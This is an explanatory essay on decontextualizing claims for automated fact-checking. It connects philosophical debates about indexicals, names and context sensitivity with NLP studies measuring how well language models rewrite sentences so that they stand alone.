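Some philosophers doubt that indexicals are special even in explaining action. Ruth Millikan argues in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that people who act on a thing don't generally have to take account of the relation between an indexical and what it refers to. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that essential indexicals have any philosophically interesting role. Perry replied in 2022 that many critics had misread him. He meant that "The meeting starts now" tells a colleague why someone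 is rushing off, while "The meeting starts at noon" may not, even though both seem to express the same proposition. Fact-checkers don't need to settle this dispute, which is about thought, communication and action.

Claims about what people believed are harder to make independent of context. Perry imagines seeing a messy shopper in a supermarket mirror and failing to recognise himself. He points and says truly, "I believe that he is making a mess." At that moment, "Perry believed that he himself was making a mess" is false. But "Perry believed that Perry was making a mess" has a reading on which it is true, since the man he pointed at was Perry. A program that replaces every pronoun with a name could therefore change the verdict on a claim about what a politician knew or a defendant intended.

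Quine, too, made an exception for reports of speech and belief. The purpose of such a report determines how far it may depart from the original words. He thought that even after we replace all the indexicals, a report can count as true for one purpose and false for another.

### Names are shared, and descriptions add claims

The recipe replaces "I" and "he" with names. But many people are called David Ortiz, and Heck describes two theories of how such a name works. On the first, "David Ortiz" is ambiguous like "bank", so each person has a separate name, which we could write as David Ortiz₁, David Ortiz₂ and so on. On the second, there is a single name that is true of all of them, which is why we can say "There are many David Ortizes."

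Heck came to prefer the second theory because of surnames, as in "Ortiz is next up to bat". It seems implausible that English contains a different surname "Ortiz" for each person who has it. If that is right, "David Ortiz is Dominican" has a truth value only when someone uses it, because only a particular use picks out one David Ortiz. Recanati, in *Contextualism and Anti-Contextualism in the Philosophy of Language*, also treats names as a kind of indexical. He objects that on the standard view, knowing English would require knowing who bears every name.

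A fact-checker doesn't have to choose between these theories. If names are ambiguous, an eternal sentence about David Ortiz₁ exists, but writers ordinarily leave out the subscript. If names are indexicals, the sentence with the bare name isn't eternal. Either way, the name alone doesn't identify the man, and a search can return evidence about someone else, as with the footballer Ann Jansson.

The natural remedy is to add a description, but a description has truth conditions of its own. Russell analysed sentences of the form "The F is G" like this:

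exactly one thing is F, and that thing is G

"Okafor inspected the bridge" requires only that Okafor inspected it, but "The chief engineer of Leeds inspected the bridge" also requires that Leeds has exactly one chief engineer. If Okafor is really the deputy, replacing her name with that description may make the claim false even though she did inspect the bridge.

Perry imagines that he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he shaved that morning and went to a different supermarket, the A & P. His belief that he is making a mess is true, but the claim that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi is making a mess is false. Perry used the case to argue about belief, but it also shows that rewriting a claim by replacing a pronoun with a description can make a true claim false.

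Philosophers disagree about how to judge a claim when nobody fits the description. Russell's analysis makes the claim false, while P. F. Strawson held that the question of its truth does not arise. A verifier has to make the same choice between "refuted" and "cannot be judged", and an editor will want to know whether the claim is wrong about the inspection or the job title. Separate experiments address how much description a rewriter should risk adding.

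### Recanati's objections, and what survives them

Recanati rejects the Eternalization Principle because he doubts that eternal sentences exist. Besides names, he gives these reasons:

- Full descriptions depend on context too. Suppose John wrongly thinks that Bush is still president, and Bush is in the next room. Someone who knows this can say that John will be surprised to meet "the President of the USA" there, and mean Bush.
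- Words like "everybody" and "some" range over a group that the context supplies. "Some triangles are equilateral" could be about all triangles or only those on a blackboard. We can describe the group, but the description may need a context of its own.
- Standards of precision vary. J. L. Austin's example was "France is hexagonal", which is good enough for a general but not for a geographer.
- English may have no truly tenseless verbs. The "is" in "Snow is white" may be the ordinary present tense, which context leads us to read as timeless.

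He also argues that ordinary predicates depend on context. He admits that defenders of eternal sentences have a reply to each of these arguments, and that only some of the arguments, if they succeed, would show that eternal sentences are impossible.

The argument about groups is the most troublesome for claims taken from texts, because "all the patients" rarely means all the patients in the world. Every description of the group may leave something to context, but "all the patients in the trial" has far fewer possible readings than "all the patients", and adding the trial's name and dates leaves fewer still. A rewriter can make a claim specific enough for a reliable verdict even if some context could still change its meaning.

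The best defence of the principle comes from a distinction that Recanati himself draws. The claim that an eternal sentence can exactly express every *thought* is much stronger than the claim that one can make every *statement*, and he rejects the stronger claim. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson suggested that people keep track of times and places with a "private logbook and an ego-centred map", which no public sentence reproduces. But a statement is public. When Okafor says that she inspected the bridge, she tells all her listeners the same thing about the same person, even though each may think of her in a different way.

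On this distinction, Perry's shopper is a counterexample only to the claim about thoughts. Yet Recanati credits Perry and Hector-Neri Castañeda with turning philosophers against the thesis that people can always rephrase indexical sentences. Fact-checkers judge statements, so the essential indexical gives them little reason to give up on rewriting. Shared names, false descriptions and unstated groups give them more reason to do so, because each can change a verdict.

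Quine never expected people to write in eternal sentences. He compared them to the silver dollars behind a currency, which people count in but seldom see. He advised expanding a sentence only enough to prevent confusion likely to arise in the actual argument. The claim about the bridge can just say "Leeds" in a Yorkshire council's records, but it needs the name of the country in a database that also covers Leeds, Alabama.

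## Writing missing context back into a claim

Quine advised people to expand a sentence only as far as an argument requires, but a program that rewrites thousands of claims needs more exact instructions. Later researchers have generally started from the definition that Choi, Palomaki and colleagues gave in *Decontextualization* (2021).

### A definition and six kinds of edit

Choi and colleagues start with a sentence and its context, by which they mean the sentences before it. A rewritten sentence is valid if it meets two conditions:

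1. A reader can interpret it with no context at all.
2. Its truth conditions without any context are the same as those of the original sentence in its context.

The paper's main example comes from a Wikipedia article about Croatia at the football World Cup. After listing the tournaments in which the team has played, the article continues: "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". Someone who sees only this sentence can't tell which team or competition it refers to. The rewritten version replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national football team's", adds "in the FIFA World Cup" after "thus far", and leaves the rest unchanged.

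The second condition concerns only truth conditions, so a rewriter doesn't have to preserve what a sentence merely implies, such as that Croatia has never won.

Choi and colleagues sort the possible changes into six types.

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or description | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" |
| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
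| Remove a connecting phrase | "For instance" disappears from a sentence about Alaska |
| Add a phrase to a noun | "all fights" becomes "all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
| Add a phrase to the whole sentence | "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" follows a statement that a film won the Palme d'Or |
| Add background | "Charles Darwin" becomes "Charles Darwin, an English naturalist and biologist" |

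The last edit is optional. It makes a sentence easier to read, and Choi and colleagues found it in 10% of the 200 sentences they analysed by hand. But a fact-checker then also needs evidence that Darwin was English and a naturalist.

Removing a connecting phrase can also remove meaning. Dropping "for instance" loses nothing, but Choi and colleagues also list "therefore" among the phrases to remove, and without it a sentence no longer indicates that the previous sentence gave the reason.

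### How many sentences can stand alone

Choi and colleagues paid annotators to rewrite 11,290 Wikipedia sentences as training data. The annotators judged that 31% already stood alone and 60% could after edits. They gave up on the remaining 9%, which were often part of a story or relied heavily on the few sentences before them. For example, an article on temperature explains how much more energy it takes to melt ice than to warm the same mass of water by one degree, then adds that the metals' ratios are even greater. To make that last sentence stand alone, a rewriter would have to repeat most of the explanation.

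These percentages come from relatively easy text. Choi and colleagues chose their sentences so that simple edits would work for about 90% of them, and they left out plot summaries because those so often failed. In a pilot study, they found news and fiction substantially harder than encyclopedia articles. Social media posts were also difficult because they depend on a particular social setting. Within Wikipedia, annotators had more trouble with medical and mathematical articles than with popular history. The 9% is therefore probably too low for most other kinds of text.

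The annotators also disagreed about which sentences belonged in which group, with an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of only 0.30. Choi and colleagues reached 0.51 when they labelled sentences themselves. On the simpler question of whether a sentence could stand alone, the paid annotators agreed 85% of the time, but even a program that always answered "yes" would have matched them 88% of the time.

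One disputed sentence tells how Pollux begged Zeus to make his dead brother Castor immortal. Some annotators thought it depended too much on the rest of the story to stand alone, while two put "In Greek mythology" in front of it. Both views are reasonable, because the added phrase makes the sentence clear enough to check but doesn't explain why Castor was mortal and Pollux wasn't.

Annotators who agreed that a sentence needed editing often edited it differently, and only about a third of individual edits matched another annotator's. But when Choi and colleagues reviewed 100 of the rewritten sentences, they accepted 88 as both correct and fluent. A sentence can have several good standalone versions, so a system's version isn't necessarily wrong if it differs from the human one.

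In the pilot, 10% to 20% of sentences required information from outside their own paragraph, and the page title was often crucial. A program that sees only the preceding few sentences will sometimes be unable to find the right name.

### How well models rewrite

Scores from 2021 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show a problem with how researchers measure rewriting. Choi and colleagues trained the language model T5 on their data. Expert judges found 67.5% of its rewritten sentences sufficient and correct, compared with 78.5% of the human ones. *Get the Gist?* (Kane and Schubert, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 20 examples and no training. Judges accepted 74.5% of its sentences and 87.5% of the human ones. In both studies, the model's score was about 85% of the human score.

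Automatic scoring gave very different results. T5 exactly matched one of the human versions for 52% of sentences, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5. One reason is that GPT-3.5 edited too much, changing 91% of sentences while people changed 78%. It overedited more when Kane and Schubert tested it on telephone conversations, making sentences 34% longer while people made them 8% longer.

In *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025) used GPT-4o on the 2021 data. They used SARI, a score that compares the words a system adds and deletes with those people added and deleted.

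| Method | SARI |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 0.373 |
| Older program that only replaces pronouns and other references | 0.412 |
| GPT-4o, told which parts of the sentence are unclear | 0.485 |
| The same, with a selection of relevant context and a plan | 0.499 |
| T5, trained on the data in 2021 | 0.522 |

T5 learned from the same pool of annotators who wrote the reference answers, so it also learned their habits, such as how much background to add. Its score therefore doesn't show that a model from 2021 understands context better than GPT-4o. The increase from 0.373 to 0.485 is more informative. Most of it came from having the model first identify the unclear parts of the sentence, and much less came from choosing the right context or planning the order of the additions. This fits Kane and Schubert's finding that models tend to change things that were already clear.

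A sentence usually needs only a few extra words to stand alone. Deng and colleagues calculate an average of six, from a context of 137 words. In their method, a model divides the sentence and its context into short units, finds the unclear ones, and selects the units that explain them. The method keeps just over 20 words of context.

They designed the method partly because earlier ones dropped causes, conditions and contrasts, but one of their own successful examples puts a borrowed phrase in the wrong place. A Wikipedia paragraph says that Eileen Davidson played the soap opera character Ashley Abbott until 1988, and that other actresses then took over "until Davidson's return in 1999". The rewritten sentence attaches this phrase to Davidson's own time in the role, so it can be read as saying that she played Abbott until she came back.

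In *ClaimDB* (2026), a newer model, GPT-5, wrote claims from question-answer pairs, and a panel of other language models found that only 1.7% of the claims relied on outside context. This is encouraging, but the task is easier than rewriting a sentence from the middle of a document, which may depend on a title, a table or a paragraph two pages earlier. A question and its answer already contain nearly everything the claim needs.

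### Dates that the definition leaves out

The rewritten Croatia sentence deliberately keeps "thus far". Choi and colleagues assume that readers of the new sentence share the time, place and culture of the original's readers, so words that depend on these don't need rewriting. That assumption is sensible when a search engine shows someone a sentence from a current web page today. It fails for a database of checked claims, where "Croatia's best result thus far" could still be marked "true" even if Croatia later won the tournament.

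Some newer systems add dates. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a prompt that instructs a model to date every claim from a doctor's note, and to work out "yesterday" from the date of the note. *PACE* requires a date only where readers would need one to understand the claim by itself. If an event has several time details, such as a start and an end, they must stay together in one claim.

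Dating every claim makes it harder to forget a date that matters, but an added date can be ambiguous. "The patient takes warfarin, 3 March 2026" could mean that the treatment began that day or that the doctor wrote the note then. Leaving the date out is probably worse for anything that changes. *CoVer* (2026) lists missing or mismatched time frames as one of three main reasons for wrong verdicts by a system that checks claims against conflicting evidence. Evidence that was right at one stage of an event contradicted a later update, and the system sometimes chose the outdated version.

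### Adding as little as possible

A rewriter who adds every available detail will satisfy Choi and colleagues' definition but may produce a claim that nobody can verify. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose two criteria. *Decontextuality* is essentially Choi and colleagues' definition. *Minimality* is a rule for choosing between several versions that all meet it. If M is the set of these versions, and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support version m, the rule is:

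choose the m in M for which E(m) contains the most documents

They call a claim that meets both criteria a molecular fact, because it is larger than an atomic one but no larger than necessary.

One example is the claim about Ann Jansson and the 1986 European Athletics Championships. "Ann Jansson won a medal" isn't in M, because it could be about someone else with that name. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal" is in M, as is a version that also gives her date of birth and club. The shorter version is better because more documents support it.

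However, the rule can't choose between versions of a false claim, the kind a fact-checker most wants to catch. If the footballer never won a medal, no document supports any version of the claim, so every version scores zero. Gunjal and Durrett's examples suggest solving this by preferring details that documents about the person usually mention. For instance, they would describe a man called Jason Martin as a "rugby player" rather than as a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys.

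In practice their program doesn't count documents. It uses GPT-4 Turbo in two steps:

1. The model names the subject of the claim, lists other people or things with the same name that it knows of, and picks the kind of detail that would separate them. For David Heyman it picks occupation, because the film producer and the health official of that name are both British. For Ruth Bader Ginsburg it finds nobody else and adds nothing.
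2. The model takes that detail from the original answer and adds it to the claim.

Metropolitansky and Larson object that the program relies on the model's memory instead of the text, and so may introduce errors. The objection is partly right, since the model may have no information about a second Ann Jansson. But the answer being checked won't normally mention that another person has the same name, so a system has to get this information from somewhere else. Looking the name up would be safer than relying on memory.

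### Overloaded claims and shared names

SAFE, the web-search system from 2024, first splits each sentence into claims without using the context. A separate prompt then gives a model each claim and the whole answer, and tells it to replace vague references. Gunjal and Durrett compared this prompt with their own program and with a simple prompt that told the model to add necessary context.

Gunjal and Durrett first measured how often rewriting adds unnecessary facts to a claim, using 812 claims from a collection of ChatGPT answers. One claim was "The album was released in 2018." The simple prompt rewrote it to say that the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album was released in 2018, which adds the fact that the album is a compilation. Gunjal and Durrett had a model write an article that supported the other facts in the answer but didn't mention the extra one. If a verifier accepted the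 original claim but rejected the rewritten one, they checked by hand whether the addition had been necessary.

Unnecessary additions of this kind affected 1.7% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple prompt. Many of the other flagged additions were justified. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "In the US", even though this gives the verifier one more thing to confirm.

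Even the lower rate adds up over a long answer. If an answer contains 15 claims and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one overloaded claim is 23% at the lower rate and 78% at the higher one. An extra detail does no harm when the evidence confirms it, so these figures reflect the risk more than the actual damage. The experiment deliberately used articles that left the detail out.

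The second test used 726 claims from machine-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A verdict counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and relied on a document about the right person.

| Rewriting method | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (atomic claims) | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
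| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Gunjal and Durrett's program | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |

Every rewriting method helped, but even the best one led to the right verdict on fewer than four in ten unsupported claims. The overall percentages look much better only because about 84% of the claims in the sample were supported.

Gunjal and Durrett also reviewed 25 claims by hand. They found 76% of SAFE's claims still ambiguous, though none were overloaded. SAFE's prompt typically replaces "she" with a name, which isn't enough when two people share that name. The simple prompt had the opposite problem, with 56% of its claims overloaded. Their own program did best, with 52% of its claims neither ambiguous nor overloaded. Each of the 25 claims counts for four percentage points, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the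 exact figures.

The hardest claims came where a biography switched from one person to another with the same name. All the methods did much worse there because the earlier sentences were about the wrong person. Claims improved considerably when the program received correct descriptions of both people from Wikipedia, so much of the difficulty came from missing information about who the two people were.

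*FaithLens* (2025) limits additions more simply. Its prompt has the model first decide whether a claim already stands alone, and rewrite it only if it doesn't, with as few changes as possible. For example, "In this state" becomes "In the state of nature". This should reduce unnecessary edits, but it gives the model no way to choose between two short descriptions of the same person.

### Claimify's three stages and its right to refuse

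All the methods so far assume that the context contains an answer. Metropolitansky and Larson designed Claimify for cases in which it doesn't. Claimify also interprets a sentence before splitting it, whereas SAFE splits the sentence first and then repairs the pieces. Interpreting first prevents the pieces from getting different interpretations.

In the selection stage, a model reads each sentence with the question and the five sentences on either side, and keeps only the parts that evidence could confirm or refute. It drops words like "iconic" from the sentence about the American flag.

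**Disambiguation.** The model then looks for two kinds of ambiguity, this time using only the question and the five preceding sentences. *Referential* ambiguity is about what a word refers to, such as "they" or "next year", and *structural* ambiguity is about how the parts of a sentence fit together. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. If readers learn from the context that Company A builds solar panels and Company B helps farms save water, they would probably choose the second meaning. If they learn only that both companies are called "environmental pioneers", they couldn't choose.

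If a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation of a sentence, Claimify's model rewrites the sentence to match it. Otherwise, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.

**Decomposition.** The model splits the clarified sentence into claims and uses square brackets to mark anything it inferred from context. In an answer about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets let readers see which words the model added and treat them with more suspicion.

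The model runs the selection and disambiguation stages three times for each sentence, and the sentence continues only if at least two runs succeed.

When Claimify refuses a sentence, it drops all of it, including any clear parts, so a writer could avoid scrutiny by being vague. For example, it refused a sentence about CNN calling solar power one of the best potential solutions to the climate crisis, partly because the sentence included the phrase "10 years from now" and nothing in the context gave the current year. The sentence also contained the claim that solar power emits no greenhouse gases, and this went unchecked too.

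Refusals seem to be rare, though. For one of their tests, Metropolitansky and Larson removed fragments, questions, list introductions and references, which made up about 8% of the sentences, and also removed the refused sentences. That left 91%, so refusals accounted for only about 1%.

Some refused sentences would be easy to resolve with a search. One mentions "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi" in February 2018, which leaves open whether Taniguchi announced the project or created it. Taniguchi designed the mascots for the Tokyo Olympics, so the second reading is almost certainly right. But a system that searches for evidence and then picks the interpretation that fits will tend to rate doubtful sentences as true. Claimify's rule avoids this by settling the meaning before anyone looks at the evidence.

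The model that Magomere and colleagues trained with rewards follows the same rule. It stops and outputs "Cannot be decontextualized" if several reasonable meanings remain. It may replace a pronoun, a partial name or an abbreviation only if the full form appears in the question or the context.

### When rewriting changes the facts

A rewriter can also change what the source claims. Metropolitansky and Larson had a language model check whether each extracted claim was entailed by the sentence, its context and the question together. The share of claims that passed was 99.0% for Claimify, 99.2% for VeriScore, 96.6% for SAFE and 89.1% for DnDScore. SAFE extracted roughly 60 claims per answer, so about two per answer were unfaithful on average.

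One such claim mentioned "NASA's Curiosity rover" when the answer had said only "Curiosity rover". The addition is true, but it came from the model's memory. Another error came from a wrongly resolved reference. An answer listed several medical advances and noted, under digital health, that "these technologies" could make healthcare more affordable. The extracted claim attributed this potential benefit to brain mapping, single-cell analysis and everything else in the list. If a verifier rejected that claim, the answer would be marked wrong for a statement it didn't contain.

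Asking a model to make everything explicit can lead to more such additions. *ATOM* (2025) describes a system that builds a database of dated facts from news text. Splitting the text into standalone facts first helped the system find about 31% more of the facts on a reference list, but its precision fell by about 9% because the model inferred plausible facts that were not on the list. Some of these may have been correct, since reference lists are rarely complete. The model also left dates off some facts, and those dates were then missing from the database.

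The most serious changes contradict the source. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested whether a model would replace a statement in a text with information from its training. Yen had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write biographies of well-known people, and changed a year in 176 of them. Yen then had the same model split the altered biographies into claims under different instructions.

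| Instruction | Claims that contradicted the source |
|---|---|
| Correct any facts that you know to be wrong | 4.3% |
| The same, with a method that gives the source more weight | 2.3% |
| Replace vague phrases with details that you know | 0.5% |
| Split in the style of FActScore | 0.3% |
| Follow a rule about formatting | 0.3% |
| Split into claims and replace pronouns | 0.2% |
| Use only the biography and correct nothing | 0.2% |

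The model mostly followed its instructions, so a developer can prevent most of these changes by choosing the instruction carefully. Telling the model to use only the biography worked much better than the method in the second row, which adjusts the model's word choices as it writes. The figures of 0.5% and below are upper limits. Yen read the 13 flagged claims from the FActScore-style and pronoun-replacing runs and found only one real replacement in each. Most of the others were broken fragments such as "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet".

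But the 4.3% understates the problem, because most claims in a biography don't contain a year for the model to correct. Among claims that gave either the altered year or the original one, 108 of 170 gave the original when the model was told to correct errors, compared with 4 of 186 when it was told to split and replace pronouns.

The instruction to replace vague phrases is also riskier than its 0.5% figure suggests, because that figure counts only contradictions. When Yen used the same instruction on biographies full of pronouns and vague wording, 157 claims contained details from memory that were not in the source, while 308 only restated the source. Those biographies resemble the texts that most need rewriting, and an instruction to make claims specific can easily result in details being added from memory.

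Yen tested one small model, using altered years and famous people about whom the model had learned a great deal. The experiment doesn't show how often larger models correct claims in real fact-checking, and Yen didn't measure the effect on the final scores. But whenever a model does correct a claim, the verifier approves the corrected version and the answer gets credit for a fact it got wrong, as Huang warned.

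## Arguments that some context can never be written out

A program can replace "she" with a name and "yesterday" with a date because such words obviously depend on context. Several philosophers argue that sentences without such words also depend on context, and some argue that no rewriting can remove this dependence.

### Things that no word stands for

Perry's son looked out of the window in Palo Alto and said "It is raining". In a 1986 paper, Perry pointed out that the weather in Palo Alto made this statement true, though no word in it refers to Palo Alto. He called the place an *unarticulated constituent*, a part of what someone says that no part of the sentence stands for.

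In "Everyone was there", the word "there" at least prompts a reader to look for a place, but nothing indicates which people the speaker means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar examples. Mark, who is 185 cm tall, is short in a conversation about basketball players but not in one about Americans in general. "Mary and John got married and had a child" usually conveys that the wedding came first, though no word gives the order. If a program splits that sentence into two claims, it removes the "and" and loses the order.

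Robyn Carston and Recanati think listeners supply such details by working out what the speaker means, not because a rule of language requires them to. Recanati separates *saturation*, which fills the gap a word like "she" leaves, from *modulation*, which adjusts a meaning even though no word requires it. Modulation can narrow "all the students" to one class, or stretch "swallowed" to describe a cash machine keeping a credit card.

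Recanati invented a case, which *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited* retells, to show that the place in "It is raining" is optional. During a long drought, rain detectors all over a territory can set off a single bell, and a light on a board shows which detector rang it. A weatherman in the next room hears the bell and shouts "It's raining!" He has no particular place in mind, and he is right if it is raining anywhere in the territory. The case isn't decisive, because one could answer that he means the whole territory.

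The context missing from these examples can easily be put into words, as "It is raining in Palo Alto" does for the place. The difficulty is noticing that the place is missing, since a program that looks for pronouns and vague dates will find nothing to replace.

### Painted leaves, cut grass and cut cake

Charles Travis's best-known example is harder to repair. Pia has a Japanese maple with russet leaves. She thinks leaves should be green, so she paints them and says, "The leaves are green now," which seems true. Then a botanist phones, looking for green leaves for a study of green-leaf chemistry. Pia offers hers and says that they are green, but this time her statement seems false. Donaldson and Lepore note that she is talking about the same tree both times, and that its leaves haven't changed colour in between. Travis concludes that what counts as green depends on the occasion, a view known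 as *occasion sensitivity*.

John Searle made a similar point about the word "cut", which *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) discusses at length. Someone who stabs a lawn with a knife hasn't obeyed the order to cut the grass, and someone who runs a lawnmower over a cake hasn't cut the cake in the way the speaker wanted. Searle attributes the difference to *background assumptions*, the things everyone takes for granted about lawns and cakes, and denies that "cut" is ambiguous. At a firm that sells strips of turf, "cut the grass" could well mean slicing it.

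Such assumptions are endless. A customer who orders steak with fried potatoes doesn't specify that the steak must not arrive encased in concrete or be stuffed into the customer's pockets. If either happened, the customer would rightly say that the restaurant hadn't carried out the order.

In a 1978 passage that *A contextualist challenge* quotes, Searle limited his thesis to "a large number of cases" rather than applying it to every sentence.

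### Cases that nobody foresaw

Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that even if we define a word so carefully that everybody agrees on how to apply it, that agreement can break down. Suppose an animal that looks and behaves like a cat later grows to a gigantic size, or someone can revive it from death. We could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and our past use of "cat" doesn't settle which is right. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture* and described it as the possibility of vagueness. A stricter rule can make a vague word more exact, but it covers only the cases its author thought of.

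Something like this happened to the word "planet". In 2005, astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a distant body about the size of Pluto, and had to decide whether it was a planet. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto. Pluto hadn't changed, but a database that had marked "The solar system has nine planets" as true then needed correcting.

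*Open Texture* argues that nobody can conclusively verify a factual sentence, because nobody can foresee every situation in which its words might apply. But *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (Ben-Yami, 2025) criticises Waismann for not clearly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Whether an animal will grow to a gigantic size next week is a question of fact, and fact-checkers always face that kind of uncertainty. More evidence about the animal can settle that question, but not whether it would still be a cat, which is a question about the word "cat".

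### Why more words may not settle it

A more explicit sentence from Pia would not necessarily answer Travis, because it could still be ambiguous or make a different claim. "The leaves are naturally green" excludes paint, but if the colour comes from algae growing on the leaves, a gardener might accept the sentence and the botanist might reject it. "The leaves contain chlorophyll" is more precise than the original, but it makes a different claim. It is also true of living russet leaves, whose chlorophyll is hidden by red pigments, and the botanist would reject those leaves.

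Recanati points out that stating a background assumption requires more words, which we understand only with the help of further assumptions. Searle nevertheless maintained that people can say whatever they can mean. Recanati considers a weaker version, on which a speaker can state any single assumption but never all of them at once. He thinks this version is too weak for Searle's purposes. It is nearly enough for fact-checking, though, because a rewriter needs to state only the assumptions that someone might get wrong.

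The regress shows that some doubt is always possible, but not that each new doubt is as serious as the one before. "Mow the grass" still leaves unsaid that the mower should be running, yet far fewer people would misunderstand it than "cut the grass" at the turf firm.

What Pia tells the botanist is also definite, even though her sentence could have been used to say something else. Recanati argues that a change in background assumptions can change what a speaker states without changing what the sentence means. For example, "Cut the grass" has the same meaning whether it is used to order someone to mow the grass or to slice it, but these are two different orders. A rewriter therefore has something definite to preserve, even if no wording preserves it in every imaginable setting.

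Donaldson and Lepore think that Travis can't state his theory consistently. He explains that "The leaves are green" can be true because the leaves counted as green on the occasion when someone said it. But this is a general rule about when the sentence is true, and they take him to deny that such rules exist. They also object that if "green" in his rule has the sense that suits his own article, the rule wrongly imposes that sense on every other occasion. These objections weaken the theory more than the example, because knowing that leaves are green when they count as green doesn't help anyone decide whether Pia's leaves count as green.

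### Hidden variables

Jason Stanley argues that sentences contain more than we hear. On his view, "It's raining" has a silent slot for a place as well as one for a time:

it rains (t, l)

The context fills *l* just as it fills "here", so the place is part of the sentence after all. His main evidence, which he developed with Zoltán Szabó, is the *binding argument*:

1. "Whenever Bob lights a cigarette, it rains" can mean that it rains wherever Bob lights one.
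2. The place therefore varies with the occasions that "whenever" covers.
3. A word like "whenever" can control a place in this way only if the sentence contains a variable for places.
4. So "it rains" contains such a variable.

Recanati accepts that the sentence with "whenever Bob lights a cigarette" contains a variable, but he denies that "it rains" has one on its own. He says the added phrase works like "in London", which both introduces a variable for place and gives it a value. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore object that the argument for variables would put them into sentences that plainly don't need them.

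Stanley (2005), in a review of Recanati's *Literal Meaning*, also observes that "Every Frenchman is seated" can mean that every Frenchman in the classroom is seated, but never that every Frenchman or Dutchman is seated. This limit would be hard to explain if listeners could add whatever suited the conversation, so Stanley infers that it comes from a rule of language. Someone rewriting a claim can follow the same rule by adding words that narrow a group and treating any words that enlarge it as a new claim.

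If Stanley is right, developers could also write a checklist of what to look for: a group for "every", a comparison for "short", an activity for "ready" and a place for "rain". The list would be useful even if philosophers never agreed on whether the slots exist, since both sides agree on what is missing.

The painted-leaves example doesn't fit the list so well. Daniel Rothschild and Gabriel Segal propose treating expressions whose content regularly shifts as context-sensitive words, like "this". That keeps the standard theory of meaning intact, but a rewriter learns only that the content of "green" may shift, not which extra words would prevent it.

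Even a sentence that seems complete may depend on context. Stanley suggested that competent speakers know at least some of the truth conditions of "Some philosophers are from New York", such as that it is false if no philosopher in the world comes from there. Longworth, in *Prospects for a Truth-Conditional Account of Standing Meaning*, imagines someone saying it at a detention centre for troublesome philosophers on Mars, where it would naturally be about the inmates. He also asks whether a law professor who writes for philosophy journals counts as a philosopher, and whether a single published paper would be enough. Fact-checkers can ignore the Mars case, but whether to include people like the law professor would affect any real count of philosophers.

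### Minimal content and its tests

Cappelen and Lepore deny that most of these sentences depend on context. They accept only a few context-sensitive words, such as "I", "this" and "today", and hold that all other words contribute the same content every time. The result is a sentence's *minimal content*. When Mary looks into the fridge and says "There are no beers", the minimal content is that no beer exists anywhere. Mary would deny having said that. Cappelen and Lepore reply that people assert many things at once and don't always realise it. In *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* (2005), they argue that "It's raining" expresses something that involves no place, even though listeners typically look for one.

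The view is less odd than it sounds, because minimal content is what people can still understand from the words alone when they don't know who is speaking or why. A verifier that receives only a claim is in that position. Critics object that nobody can tell whether "Anna is ready" is true without knowing what she is ready for. Cappelen and Lepore reply that it is true if and only if Anna is ready, and that a theory of meaning doesn't have to establish whether she is. That is a fair defence of a theory of meaning, but it doesn't help fact-checkers, who do have to establish whether claims are true.

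Emma Borg, another defender of minimal content, does say what "Anna is ready" means: that Anna is ready for something. But this is almost always true. Read the same way, "All the students got an A" would almost always be false, because some student somewhere didn't. A fact-checker who judged minimal content would reach very consistent verdicts, but on statements that hardly anyone makes.

Stanley raises a related objection to Cappelen and Lepore's description of minimal content as what all uses of a sentence share. Nobody who says "Every bottle is in the fridge" is asserting that every bottle in the universe is there. Recanati, Stojanovic and Villanueva (2010) go further in *Context-Dependence, Perspective and Relativity* and declare that recent attempts to revive such views have failed, though Recanati is not neutral in this debate.

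The tests that came out of this debate may be more useful than the theory. Donaldson and Lepore describe three:

- **Reporting.** If anyone can report a sentence S as "A said that S" without knowing its context, S probably doesn't depend on context. "I'm Italian" fails, because nobody else can report it as "Bob Dole said that I am Italian."
- **Collecting.** If two people say S in different contexts and we can easily report that "A and B both said that S", S probably doesn't depend on context.
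- **Agreement.** If two people say S but we can't report that "A and B agree that S", then S does depend on context.

"It's raining" passes the first two tests. We can say that John and Herman both said that it is raining, even if they are in different cities, since each can have made his own claim. But it would be odd to say that they *agree* that it is raining, because agreement requires a single claim that both accept.

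A database that merges identical claims from different documents could use the agreement test. Suppose two reports both contain "The river is polluted", but one is about drinking water and the other is about trout. Their writers may not agree, and if they don't, the verdict on one claim shouldn't be reused for the other. Applying the test requires knowing both original contexts, so it's better for auditing a sample of merged claims than for checking each one automatically.

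### When truth depends on who is judging

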